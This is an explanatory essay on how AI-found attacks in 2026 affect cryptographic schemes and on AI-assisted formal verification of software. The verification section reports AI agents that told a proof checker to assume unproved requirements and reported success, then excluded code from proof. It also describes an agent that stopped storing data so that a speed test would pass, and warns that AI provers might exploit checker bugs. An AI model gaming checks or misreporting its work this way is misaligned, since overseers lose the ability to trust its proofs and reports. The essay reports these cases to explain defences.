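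Anthropic reports a much larger improvement against LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. An attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent, also became practical. Against Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1, three other widely studied designs, the gains were less than tenfold.

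The full ciphers all have enough rounds to withstand these attacks, and a designer who wants more margin can add rounds with little extra computation, as in AES-256. Public-key systems rarely have such a simple remedy.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false and a list of conditions on them. Each condition mentions at most three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of values meets every condition.

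Trying every choice takes up to 2^n steps. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, a method from 1985 takes about 1.618^n, which is faster but still exponential. The hypothesis was that some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Shiva Kintali's simplified version of OpenAI's proof gives, for every positive number ε, a method that solves a puzzle with n variables and m conditions in at most

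C × (n + m + 1)^c × 2^(εn)

steps, where C and c depend only on ε. However slow an exponential one names, some method eventually beats it.

The method in OpenAI's paper doesn't make any 3-SAT puzzle that fits in a computer's memory easier to solve. The formula looks alarming because an attacker can write the search for an encryption key as a 3-SAT puzzle with thousands of variables. If ε is 0.01 and the puzzle has 10,000 variables, the last factor is 2^100 instead of 2^10,000. But the other factors can be enormous. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when its method starts to do better than trying every choice. The version that achieves the paper's main result still tries every choice on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable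 universe has about 80. The simpler version in the main text needs even more, 2^(10^10) variables, before it improves on exhaustive search.

OpenAI checked its proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Szeider confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended result, except that its bound is slightly weaker, though still subexponential.

The damage so far is to theory. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must take a long time to solve, and all of those arguments now rest on a false premise. 3-SAT may still need more than polynomial time, so P may still differ from NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says the refutation lowered his confidence that P and NP differ only slightly, from 97 percent to 95 percent.

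### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal research version of Claude. One describes a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers.

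These standards build their keys from k components, each of which is a block of n numbers with a repeating structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack's running time grows as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this is quasi-polynomial growth, which is faster than any fixed power of n but slower than the subexponential growth of the best factoring methods. Leaving out constants and taking logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) is 2^64 when n is 256 and 2^81 when n is 512. Doubling the block therefore adds 17 bits of security, whereas against an exponential attack it would double the security level.

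The formula leaves out constants that make the attack useless today. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations, and even they are far from feasible. The panel calls the new attack "galactic", the usual term for methods that outperform others only on impossibly large problems.

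ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n fixed at 256, whereas the attack does best when n grows. Their designers raise security by increasing k, the number of components. With n fixed, the attack's running time rises at least exponentially with k, so the usual way of strengthening these standards still works against it.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards themselves easier to break. Other researchers have used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to design slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, but CIRG mentions these only as a separate development.

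The attack exploits the repeating structure that makes the keys small. Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices, where the numbers follow no pattern, and no faster attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems that use either structured or unstructured lattices. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the other three papers support the security of lattice encryption. A computer checked the proofs in Lean, and AI models compared the formal statements with the papers. CIRG considers the results meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices can resist quantum computers. Those systems are less efficient, but a defender who distrusts structured lattices can use them instead.

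### Growth rates and real keys

The table shows where each of the four results falls on the scale of discoveries, from a constant speedup to a polynomial attack, and what effect each has had on real systems.

| Target | How the attacker's work changed | Effect at sizes people use or proposed to use |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Exponent roughly halved | Loses about half its bits of security |
| AES with 7 rounds | Constant speedup of 200 to 800 | None on the full 10 rounds |
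| 3-SAT | Exponential to subexponential | None |
| Structured lattices | Exponential to quasi-polynomial, on quantum computers only | None so far |

The attack on HAWK did the most practical damage, although the problem still takes exponential time to solve. The two results that changed the growth rate most did not reduce users' security by any bits. Such asymptotic results still matter to defenders because each removes a reason to believe that no practical attack exists, and later researchers may reduce the constants.

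Two other claimed attacks on lattice schemes failed in 2026. In a May paper, Luo claimed to break the lattice schemes ML-KEM, HAWK, Falcon and NTRU. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* reports a fatal flaw that the cryptographer Daniel Apon confirmed. The method targets a quantity that is the same for every secret key, so finding it reveals nothing about the key.

Daniel Simon made a more serious claim, describing a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, including learning with errors. If correct, it would have forced defenders to abandon both kinds of lattices. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted the claim in August, as *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts. They showed that the algorithm discards information it needs, so no repair to Simon's proof could make the algorithm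 work.

### The secret discoveries

On December 2 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint warning. Matishak and Martin report that the agencies had learned from AI firms of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They did not name the companies or the algorithms.

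Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs won't remove them. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses, and that the November lattice papers are unrelated. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as calling the discovery new and valid, though no immediate threat.

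The public still doesn't know which algorithms are weaker, or by how much. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, notes that the companies also haven't disclosed the models, their methods, or the exact dates of the discoveries. Without a figure for the computation an attack requires, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the discoveries remove a few bits of security or change how fast the difficulty of an attack grows with key size.

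In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies told officials they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is accurate, the computing power needed to attack at least one system has fallen from astronomical to very large.

The NSA's guidance is another hint. The agency tells operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies, but it doesn't describe any of them as broken. For systems that can't yet switch, it suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. That would be strange advice if the NSA knew of a fast way to factor numbers of any size. It fits better with Valsorda's suspicion that 256-bit elliptic curves have become weaker,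 though the NSA may not want its advice to reveal what it knows.

### Why nobody can re-encrypt stored traffic

A company that learns its encryption is weak can re-encrypt its own files with something better, but not copies that someone else has already made. An eavesdropper's recording of a connection typically includes the public-key messages the two sides used to agree on an AES key. If a method of breaking that key agreement appears in 2035, the eavesdropper can calculate the key and read the recorded connection, even if AES is still sound and the company has replaced every system it owns.

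The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The only remedy for traffic they have already recorded is to make its contents worthless, for example by changing any passwords it contains. This is harder to do for medical records and the names of informants.

A forged signature, by contrast, works only against someone who still accepts the old scheme, so switching before that scheme is broken mostly solves the problem. This is a good reason to replace key agreement first, and US deadlines follow that order. An executive order of June 2026 requires the most important government systems to use post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, with everything else to follow by 2035.

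Some organizations have chosen earlier dates. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google recommended in March that organizations finish by 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their original schedule.

CIRG advises continuing the transition despite the new lattice attack, because quantum computers could break the existing systems with far fewer operations. It recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, and using hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematical problems so that an attacker has to break both. About 70 percent of browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, already uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older algorithm. An attacker who recorded this hybrid traffic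 would need practical attacks on both lattices and the older algorithm to read it.

Engineers should also design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly if it fails, a property called cryptographic agility. This is hardest for equipment with encryption built into its hardware. Such equipment may stay in service for decades, and someone who buys a device today may have to replace all of it if its scheme fails.

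### How the same skill helps defenders

Finding an attack on a scheme before anyone uses it helps the defender. The attack on HAWK appeared during NIST's contest, so it harmed no users. HAWK's designers had hoped it would protect software and websites for decades. If a hostile government had found the same shortcut after HAWK became a standard, it could have kept the attack secret, and users would have gone on trusting signatures with half the expected security.

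Human experts have reviewed encryption schemes for years, but they sometimes find flaws very late. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier post-quantum contest. AI makes such reviews much cheaper, and a designer can now commission one before submitting a scheme. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) discusses CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that Anthropic and academic researchers assembled to measure how well AI models attack them. The researchers also intend it for stress-testing new schemes before deployment. Checking the attacks a model proposes will limit the pace of review when they take too much computation to run, as happened with AES, unless the model also supplies a proof that a computer can verify.

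Failed attacks are useful too, because confidence in a hardness assumption comes largely from the record of people who tried to solve the problem and couldn't. AI can add to that record quickly. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. If a company reported that it had spent a million dollars running a leading model against unstructured lattices and made no progress, defenders would learn more than they would from a general assurance.

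AI may also prove that some problems really are hard. On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, usually written VP ≠ VNP, which is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns two ways of combining the entries of an n × n grid of numbers. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, and a computer can calculate it efficiently. The permanent adds all the same products, and the best known method takes about 2^n operations. The new proofs establish that no sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in polynomial time. Anthropic's shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

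exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. This is more than polynomial and much less than exponential.

No encryption system in common use depends on the permanent, so the result doesn't make anyone's messages safer. It matters as a step toward proving P ≠ NP, which Aaronson is now 96 percent confident is true. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out the worst case for cryptography, but it wouldn't settle whether randomly chosen keys are hard to find, as Impagliazzo's five worlds illustrate.

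The bound for the permanent also shows how little such a proof might guarantee for keys of practical length. If c is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the bound guarantees only about 18,000 operations when n is 256. A key with no other evidence of its security would be worthless. The new 3-SAT method has a similar weakness, since its advantage begins only with impossibly large inputs.

### Will more systems fall?

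Aaronson wrote in late November that it would be "astonishing" good luck if superhuman AI mathematicians failed to weaken any current protocol. He had no specific knowledge of a dangerous break, and based his view partly on how many rumors of mathematical breakthroughs at the AI companies had turned out to be true. His view is consistent with CIRG's expectation that the lattice attack will improve and with Anthropic's warning that many ciphers have received less scrutiny than they deserve.

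Others thought the evidence didn't justify the alarm. False claims that AI had broken RSA circulated for two weeks before the lattice papers appeared, and the attack those papers describe needs machines that nobody has. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly, so the dispute has little effect on what a company should do next.

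Cook (2026) gives a more specific reason for doubt in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*. Cook argues that proving a conjecture mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, breaks no encryption, because an attack requires a new idea. Cook wrote this a week before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their discoveries, but the argument was already weak. Most researchers had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and AI refuted it by inventing a new method. The attack on HAWK also needed an idea that two years of review had not produced.

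Cook's other point holds up better. He quotes the mathematician Ian Cassels, who described cryptography as a mixture of mathematics and muddle. RSA, elliptic curves and lattices have a lot of mathematical structure that an attacker can exploit, while AES and the hash function SHA-256 are mostly muddle, made of layers of scrambling with no simple pattern. The published results of 2026 largely fit this division. Full AES was not weakened, but breaking structured lattices with a quantum computer no longer takes exponential work. The LEA result is a warning against relying too much on muddle, because an attack on half the cipher that had been impossible now takes an hour. I expect further losses mainly in public-key systems, because they have more structure for a better mathematician to exploit.

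People also disagree about who should be allowed to look for these losses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. The agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it the first look at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and that foreign companies would do the research themselves.

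A pause keeps dangerous methods out of circulation for a while, but it also stops the work from which defenders would learn which systems to trust. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

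## Formal verification and its limits

Encryption depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and a better mathematician may one day refute it. The security of a formally verified program depends instead on its specification, which states exactly what the program must and must not do, and on the assumptions behind its machine-checked proof.

### From specification to checked proof

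Verification has four steps, and a person or an AI can do any of the first three.

1. Write the specification in a formal language, which leaves no room for interpretation.
2. Write the program.
3. Find a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input.
4. Run a proof checker, a small program that confirms each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

Binary search is a standard way to look up a number in a sorted list. The program tracks the range of positions, from low to high, where the number could still be, starting with the whole list. At each step, it checks the middle entry, at position (low + high)/2, rounded down. If that entry is too small, the program discards it and everything before it, and if it is too large, the program discards it and everything after it. The search ends when the program finds the number or has nothing left to search.

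The specification requires that if the program returns a position, the number is at that position, and that if it returns "absent", the number is nowhere in the list. To prove that the program meets this specification, one looks for an invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the program repeats its loop. Here the invariant is that if the number is in the list, its position is between low and high.

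- The invariant is true at the start, when the range is the whole list.
- Each pass preserves it. The middle position lies between low and high, and because the list is sorted, the entries the program discards can't include the number.
- Each pass discards at least the middle entry, so the search must end.
- If the range becomes empty, the invariant implies that the number isn't in the list, so "absent" is correct.

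This argument covers sorted lists of every length. It is also wrong about most real computers.

### What the binary-search proof misses

In the proof, low and high are whole numbers with no upper limit. Many programs store them in 32 bits, where the largest value is 2,147,483,647. Suppose a list has 1.5 billion entries and the search has narrowed to positions 1,200,000,000 to 1,400,000,000. Their sum is 2.6 billion, which doesn't fit, so on a typical machine it wraps around to −1,694,967,296. The program halves that and tries to read the entry at position −847,483,648. Depending on the language, it may crash or read memory outside the list.

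Every step of the proof is valid for integers with no size limit, for which the middle position always lies between low and high. The mistake is in using those integers to model the machine. A tool that modeled 32-bit arithmetic would require a proof that low + high never exceeds the 32-bit limit, and that proof would fail for lists of more than about 1.07 billion entries. Calculating the middle as low + (high − low)/2 fixes the problem, because no intermediate result is larger than high. In 2006 the Google engineer Joshua Bloch reported that Java's standard library had contained the bug for about nine years.

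The specification also has gaps unrelated to overflow. It doesn't cover unsorted lists or speed. A program that read all 1.5 billion entries in order would satisfy it, although binary search needs to read at most 31.

### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Finding a proof is hard because there are many ways to continue at each step. With ten plausible moves at every point, a 100-step proof is one of 10^100 possible paths. A proof checker, however, only has to confirm that each of the 100 steps follows from earlier ones. Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that a person or a machine can still construct a proof and have a small, trusted checker verify it.

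This gap between finding and checking proofs differs from the one in encryption because the defender has to do both. It is useful because the defender can accept proofs from an untrusted prover. A sound checker rejects an invalid proof, whether the AI model that wrote it made a mistake or tried to deceive its users. A failed search is also safe, since it only leaves the defender without a proof.

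The prover must not be able to change what it has to prove, however. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. When an agent couldn't prove some requirements, it told the checker to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded sections of code from proof instead. Defenders therefore have to fix the specification in advance and list every statement that the checker accepts without proof.

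Defenders also have to read the specification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it lets all the numbers except the exponent be zero. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but would reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a specification that is too weak is easier to prove than the one its writer intended.

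### The record before AI

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, counts 7,500 lines of verified C code and 200,000 lines of proof, which its members wrote by hand for the proof assistant Isabelle. On paper the proof would make a stack half a meter high. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. The original proof left out 1,200 lines of assembly and startup code. NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the group worked, reported about 460 bugs found along the way. Only 160 were in the C code, and the rest were in the design and the specification.

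The proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later removed that assumption in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* by proving that the kernel's machine code behaves as the C code does.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, written in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), that its output behaves like the source program. Its creator, Xavier Leroy, estimated that an early version took about 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years. The best evidence for its quality comes from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler bugs. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) reports that Csmith found more than 325 new bugs in three years, and that every compiler tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

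Csmith found wrong-code bugs in CompCert too, but they were in parts that the proof didn't cover. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes a passage from the Csmith paper saying that CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time.

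HACL* is a verified cryptography library. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines in F*, a language that combines programs and proofs, which tools turn into 135,000 lines of lower-level code. The proofs show that each algorithm matches a mathematical description and makes no memory errors. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges several bugs in the library's nine years of use.

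From 2012 the US defense research agency DARPA tested verified software on vehicles in a program called HACMS. In one trial, professional attackers had six weeks and unusually generous access to the computers of an unmanned helicopter running seL4, and failed to take control of it. Attackers had broken in easily before the helicopter's software was rebuilt, though one team's failure doesn't prove the new version secure.

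Verified software can also be fast. Lean (2026), the project that develops the Lean language, describes verified code that Amazon uses to add random noise to data to protect privacy. The code has more than 12,000 lines of proof, and one of its routines runs more than twice as fast as an existing library's version.

The main obstacle was the labor required. A million-line program would take more than 3,000 person-years at seL4's rate of 300 lines of verified code per person-year, and every change would require more proof.

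### How AI changed the cost of proof

In 2025 AI models could already verify many small programs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write programs that met them, with proofs. The success rate was 27 percent in Lean and 44 percent in Verus, a verifier for Rust. It reached 82 percent in Dafny, a language whose automatic solvers fill in many proof steps.

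A year later the best systems were solving nearly every problem in tests of this size. *Eureka* (2026) compares results on VERINA, a set of 189 small Lean problems. General-purpose models proved less than 20 percent of them, even with 128 attempts at each, while agents that revised their proofs in response to Lean's error messages all proved at least 84.7 percent. One of these agents, Aleph, solved every problem, and Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State-of-the-Art* says the benchmark's creators confirmed this. Agents don't need to be specialized for this work. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), ordinary coding agents outperformed purpose-built systems for Coq.

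For a while, AI models were better at writing code than at proving it correct. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 92 percent of the problems in the VeriContest benchmark but could prove only 14 percent on the first attempt. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) had closed that gap.

Larger projects were harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave agents 43 collections of connected modules to program and verify, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 percent of the requirements but finished only 27 collections. A few missing proofs matter a great deal for security, because the code may violate the unproved requirements. The agents struggled most when a proof needed a long chain of intermediate results. These tests took place in August, and stronger models have appeared since.

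The most informative case is xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed Claude agents that verified its kernel, 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in 102 days (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Their AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the two researchers' time. One of the theorems is that when a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few specified errors, even if the power fails or processor cores interfere with one another.

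The xv6 proof took two people 102 days, well under one person-year, compared with 25 person-years for seL4. This comparison somewhat overstates how much effort AI saved, because the seL4 team also designed its kernel and had to invent many of the methods. But the xv6 proof covers the compiled program, several cores running at once, and devices that write directly to memory, none of which seL4's original proof covered. The agents ran for a total of 2,153 hours to produce the proof, which takes 81 minutes to check on a 24-core machine.

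Maintenance may matter even more. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof for 26 new versions of xv6, and the median update took an agent 35 minutes. Human engineers would have been reluctant to repair thousands of lines of proof after every recompilation.

Other measurements support the same conclusion, although each comes from the people who did the work. Philipp estimates that AI cut the human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, based mainly on one encryption scheme that took six hours of supervision instead of six weeks of programming. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a factor of 350 for translating 1,276 textbook statements from one proof language to another.

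Two projects in late 2026 were much larger than xv6. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) used Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The proofs also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the size of that effort.

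| System | What the proof covers | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | The C code follows its specification | 200,000 |
| xv6 (2026) | The compiled kernel runs safely, and several commands print the right output | 1.6 million |
| Signal (2026) | Core cryptographic protections, down to machine instructions | More than 3 million |
| 123 libraries (2026) | Certain security properties of the compiled code | 180 million |

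The number of lines in a proof doesn't measure its quality or difficulty. xv6 has about 240 lines of proof per line of kernel code and seL4 has about 27, partly because AI agents write out details that people leave to automatic tools. Nobody needs to read those lines as long as the checker accepts them.

The agents still needed expert direction. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, which together contain three times as much text as their paper. They found agents poor at choosing abstractions and at planning proofs about events that happen at the same time. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal, until the researchers stopped it and stated the goal more precisely.

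### Bugs around verified systems

A verified program always depends on a trusted base, the parts that the guarantee doesn't cover but that must be correct for it to hold. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or made them return wrong answers.

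The bugs were in the specifications and in the trusted base, which included the tools and the unverified code that connected the systems to the rest of the computer. Faria (2017), in the mailing-list message *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, highlighted a less publicized result, that the study's researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching.

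Fuzzing, which runs a program on random or altered inputs, produced a similar result for an AI-verified version of the compression library zlib. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code. The fuzzing did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A second bug was also in code that the proofs did not cover.

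Better AI helps a lot with failures like these by making it practical to prove more of the system correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich removed the compiler and linker from their trusted base by verifying the finished machine code. They still have to trust the proof checker, a script that converts the kernel into a form the checker can read, and a model of the hardware.

### Flaws in verified cryptography

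In early 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi and his firm, Symbolic Software, criticized two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that specializes in verified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in code that had no proof. One put the bytes of a number in the wrong order and caused decryption failures in Signal. Another was an integer overflow, like the bug in binary search, and made the software reuse a number that has to be different for every message.

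The other four errors were in the part that Cryspen presented as verified. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two errors in the mathematical specification of the post-quantum standard ML-KEM, and another in a proof that the documentation called complete. A week later Symbolic Software described a false axiom about certain processor instructions. The proofs that relied on it were unsound, because a false axiom can be used to prove anything, including that faulty code is correct.

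The build system also skipped some proof checks by default, and Symbolic Software found that this had let false proofs through. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* reports that only 58.4 percent of the library's ML-KEM code had its proofs checked. Cryspen has since fixed at least some of the flaws.

These failures involved both the specification and the trusted base. Better AI could supply the missing proofs and compare axioms with processor manuals, but turning on the skipped checks didn't require it.

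Philipp's project shows why a specification can be harder to repair than a proof. An agent wrote software for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and swapped two inputs in the formula for calculating keys. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the formula. The software completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent program, but failed on the first encrypted message. AI can easily run such compatibility tests, but they catch a mistake only when another implementation exists and doesn't share it.

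### Spectre and other side channels

A program proved to return the right answer can still leak secrets through the time it takes, the power it uses, or some other side channel. Suppose a program provably accepts only the right eight-letter lowercase password, and that it checks one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. There are about 209 billion possible passwords, but an attacker who can measure how long each check takes can find the right one in at most 208 guesses. The check runs slightly longer with each correct letter, so the attacker can work out the letters one by one.

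Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits processors that save time by guessing what a program will do next. Suppose a verified program checks that a position lies inside a list before reading it.

1. An attacker supplies a position outside the list, where a secret byte happens to be.
2. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads the byte early.
3. Still guessing, it runs the program's next instruction, which uses the byte to choose which of 256 places in memory to load.
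4. The check fails and the processor discards its results, but a copy of the chosen place remains in its cache, a small, fast memory.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the byte.

The program never officially reads outside the list, so a proof of memory safety doesn't rule out the attack. Both the hardware and the specification, which ignored timing, were at fault. The xv6 proof has the same limitation, because it doesn't address whether one process can learn another's data.

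Programmers can avoid many timing leaks by making sure secrets never affect which instructions run or which memory the program accesses. Philipp's agents tested their cryptography for such leaks but did not prove it free of them. Better AI could make it practical to base proofs on more detailed hardware models, and could help manufacturers verify new chips. But it can't change the chips already in use, and proofs cover only the effects included in the model.

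Even ordinary hardware behavior is hard to model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their model with an emulator, a simulated processor and a real chip, and found 35 discrepancies. For instance, the disk in the model handled requests in order, while the emulator sometimes reordered them. AI clearly helps here, because agents can generate the tests, correct the model and repair the proofs that depended on it.

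### Errors in proof checkers

A proof checker can have bugs too. The worst are soundness bugs, which make it accept a proof of a false statement. Lean had one in its kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and its chief developer published an account of it in August 2026. A soundness bug in this trusted base casts doubt on every proof the checker has accepted, at least until someone checks those proofs again with a corrected version.

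A capable AI prover makes such bugs more dangerous. Human mathematicians rarely encounter one and would usually notice a strange result, but an AI trained to produce proofs that the checker accepts may use any method that works, including exploiting a bug. The remedy is to use more than one checker. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, notes that users can export Lean's proofs and check them independently. A false proof would then have to exploit a bug in every checker, and each checker is small enough for people or other AI systems to examine closely.

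The xv6 project found another error this way. After finishing the proof in Rocq, the researchers had an agent move all of it to Lean. The agent discovered that the tool that produced Lean's version of the hardware model had mistranslated "and" and "or". Redoing a million-line proof in a second language would once have taken an impractical amount of work.

### Is the specification the new bottleneck?

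Supporters of verification at scale base their case on the amount of code that AI now writes. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000, and points out that nobody had proved it correct. People can't carefully review code that arrives this quickly, but a proof checker can keep up. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that verification makes AI development more productive because a developer can accept work from many agents without inspecting all of it. It acknowledges that although AI has made proofs easier to produce, it has not by itself made them easier to trust.

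Skeptics think that making proofs easier to produce mostly moves the difficulty elsewhere. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a software toolkit into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real. But when the same AI writes the model of the program, the specification and the proof, a successful check doesn't establish that the program does what people need. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* adds that specifications are rarely complete and that code often departs from them. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found support it.

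In the xv6 project, for example, AI agents proved a theorem that the file system would survive a crash, but the theorem was worthless because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, and the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. More capable AI might have raised the problem sooner, but somebody would still have had to care whether files survive a crash.

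Kaashoek and Zeldovich also measured how much people have to get right. The theorem about typed commands depends on 4,627 lines of their own definitions and a 21,212-line model of the processor maintained by RISC-V International, an industry body. Their definitions are not much shorter than the 6,657-line kernel, which seems to favor the skeptics, but about 3,000 lines of the definitions describe memory and devices, and other projects could reuse them. Only 1,591 lines describe how the system should behave.

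Some properties have very short specifications. The main requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A second requirement is needed to rule out programs that meet the first without compressing anything. When engineers rewrite an old program, they can require the new one to behave exactly like the old one. In its translation project, Theorem wrote such a rule once and applied it to all 1,276 statements, so the human effort hardly grew with the amount of code.

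Properties that depend on an organization's intentions are much harder to specify. A hospital has to decide which employees may see which records, including in emergencies, and a proof can only confirm that the software follows those rules. If the rules give the wrong person access, an attacker can exploit them while the verified software works as designed. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The change passed every test because nobody had thought to check that the data was still being stored.

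Skeptics are right that specifying what code should do limits formal verification, but this is often less of a problem for security. Many attacks exploit mistakes such as overflows, which violate simple requirements that apply to almost any program. AI can prove that large amounts of code meet these requirements without anyone specifying everything the code should do. As more code is verified, attackers have to concentrate on incorrect specifications, unverified components and hardware. There is less to search in these areas, but a single flaw may affect many systems.

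Most software has no such proofs, and even Anthropic's 123 libraries have them only for certain properties. Programmers who write no specifications can still get one important guarantee, memory safety, by using a language whose type system works as a light form of proof.

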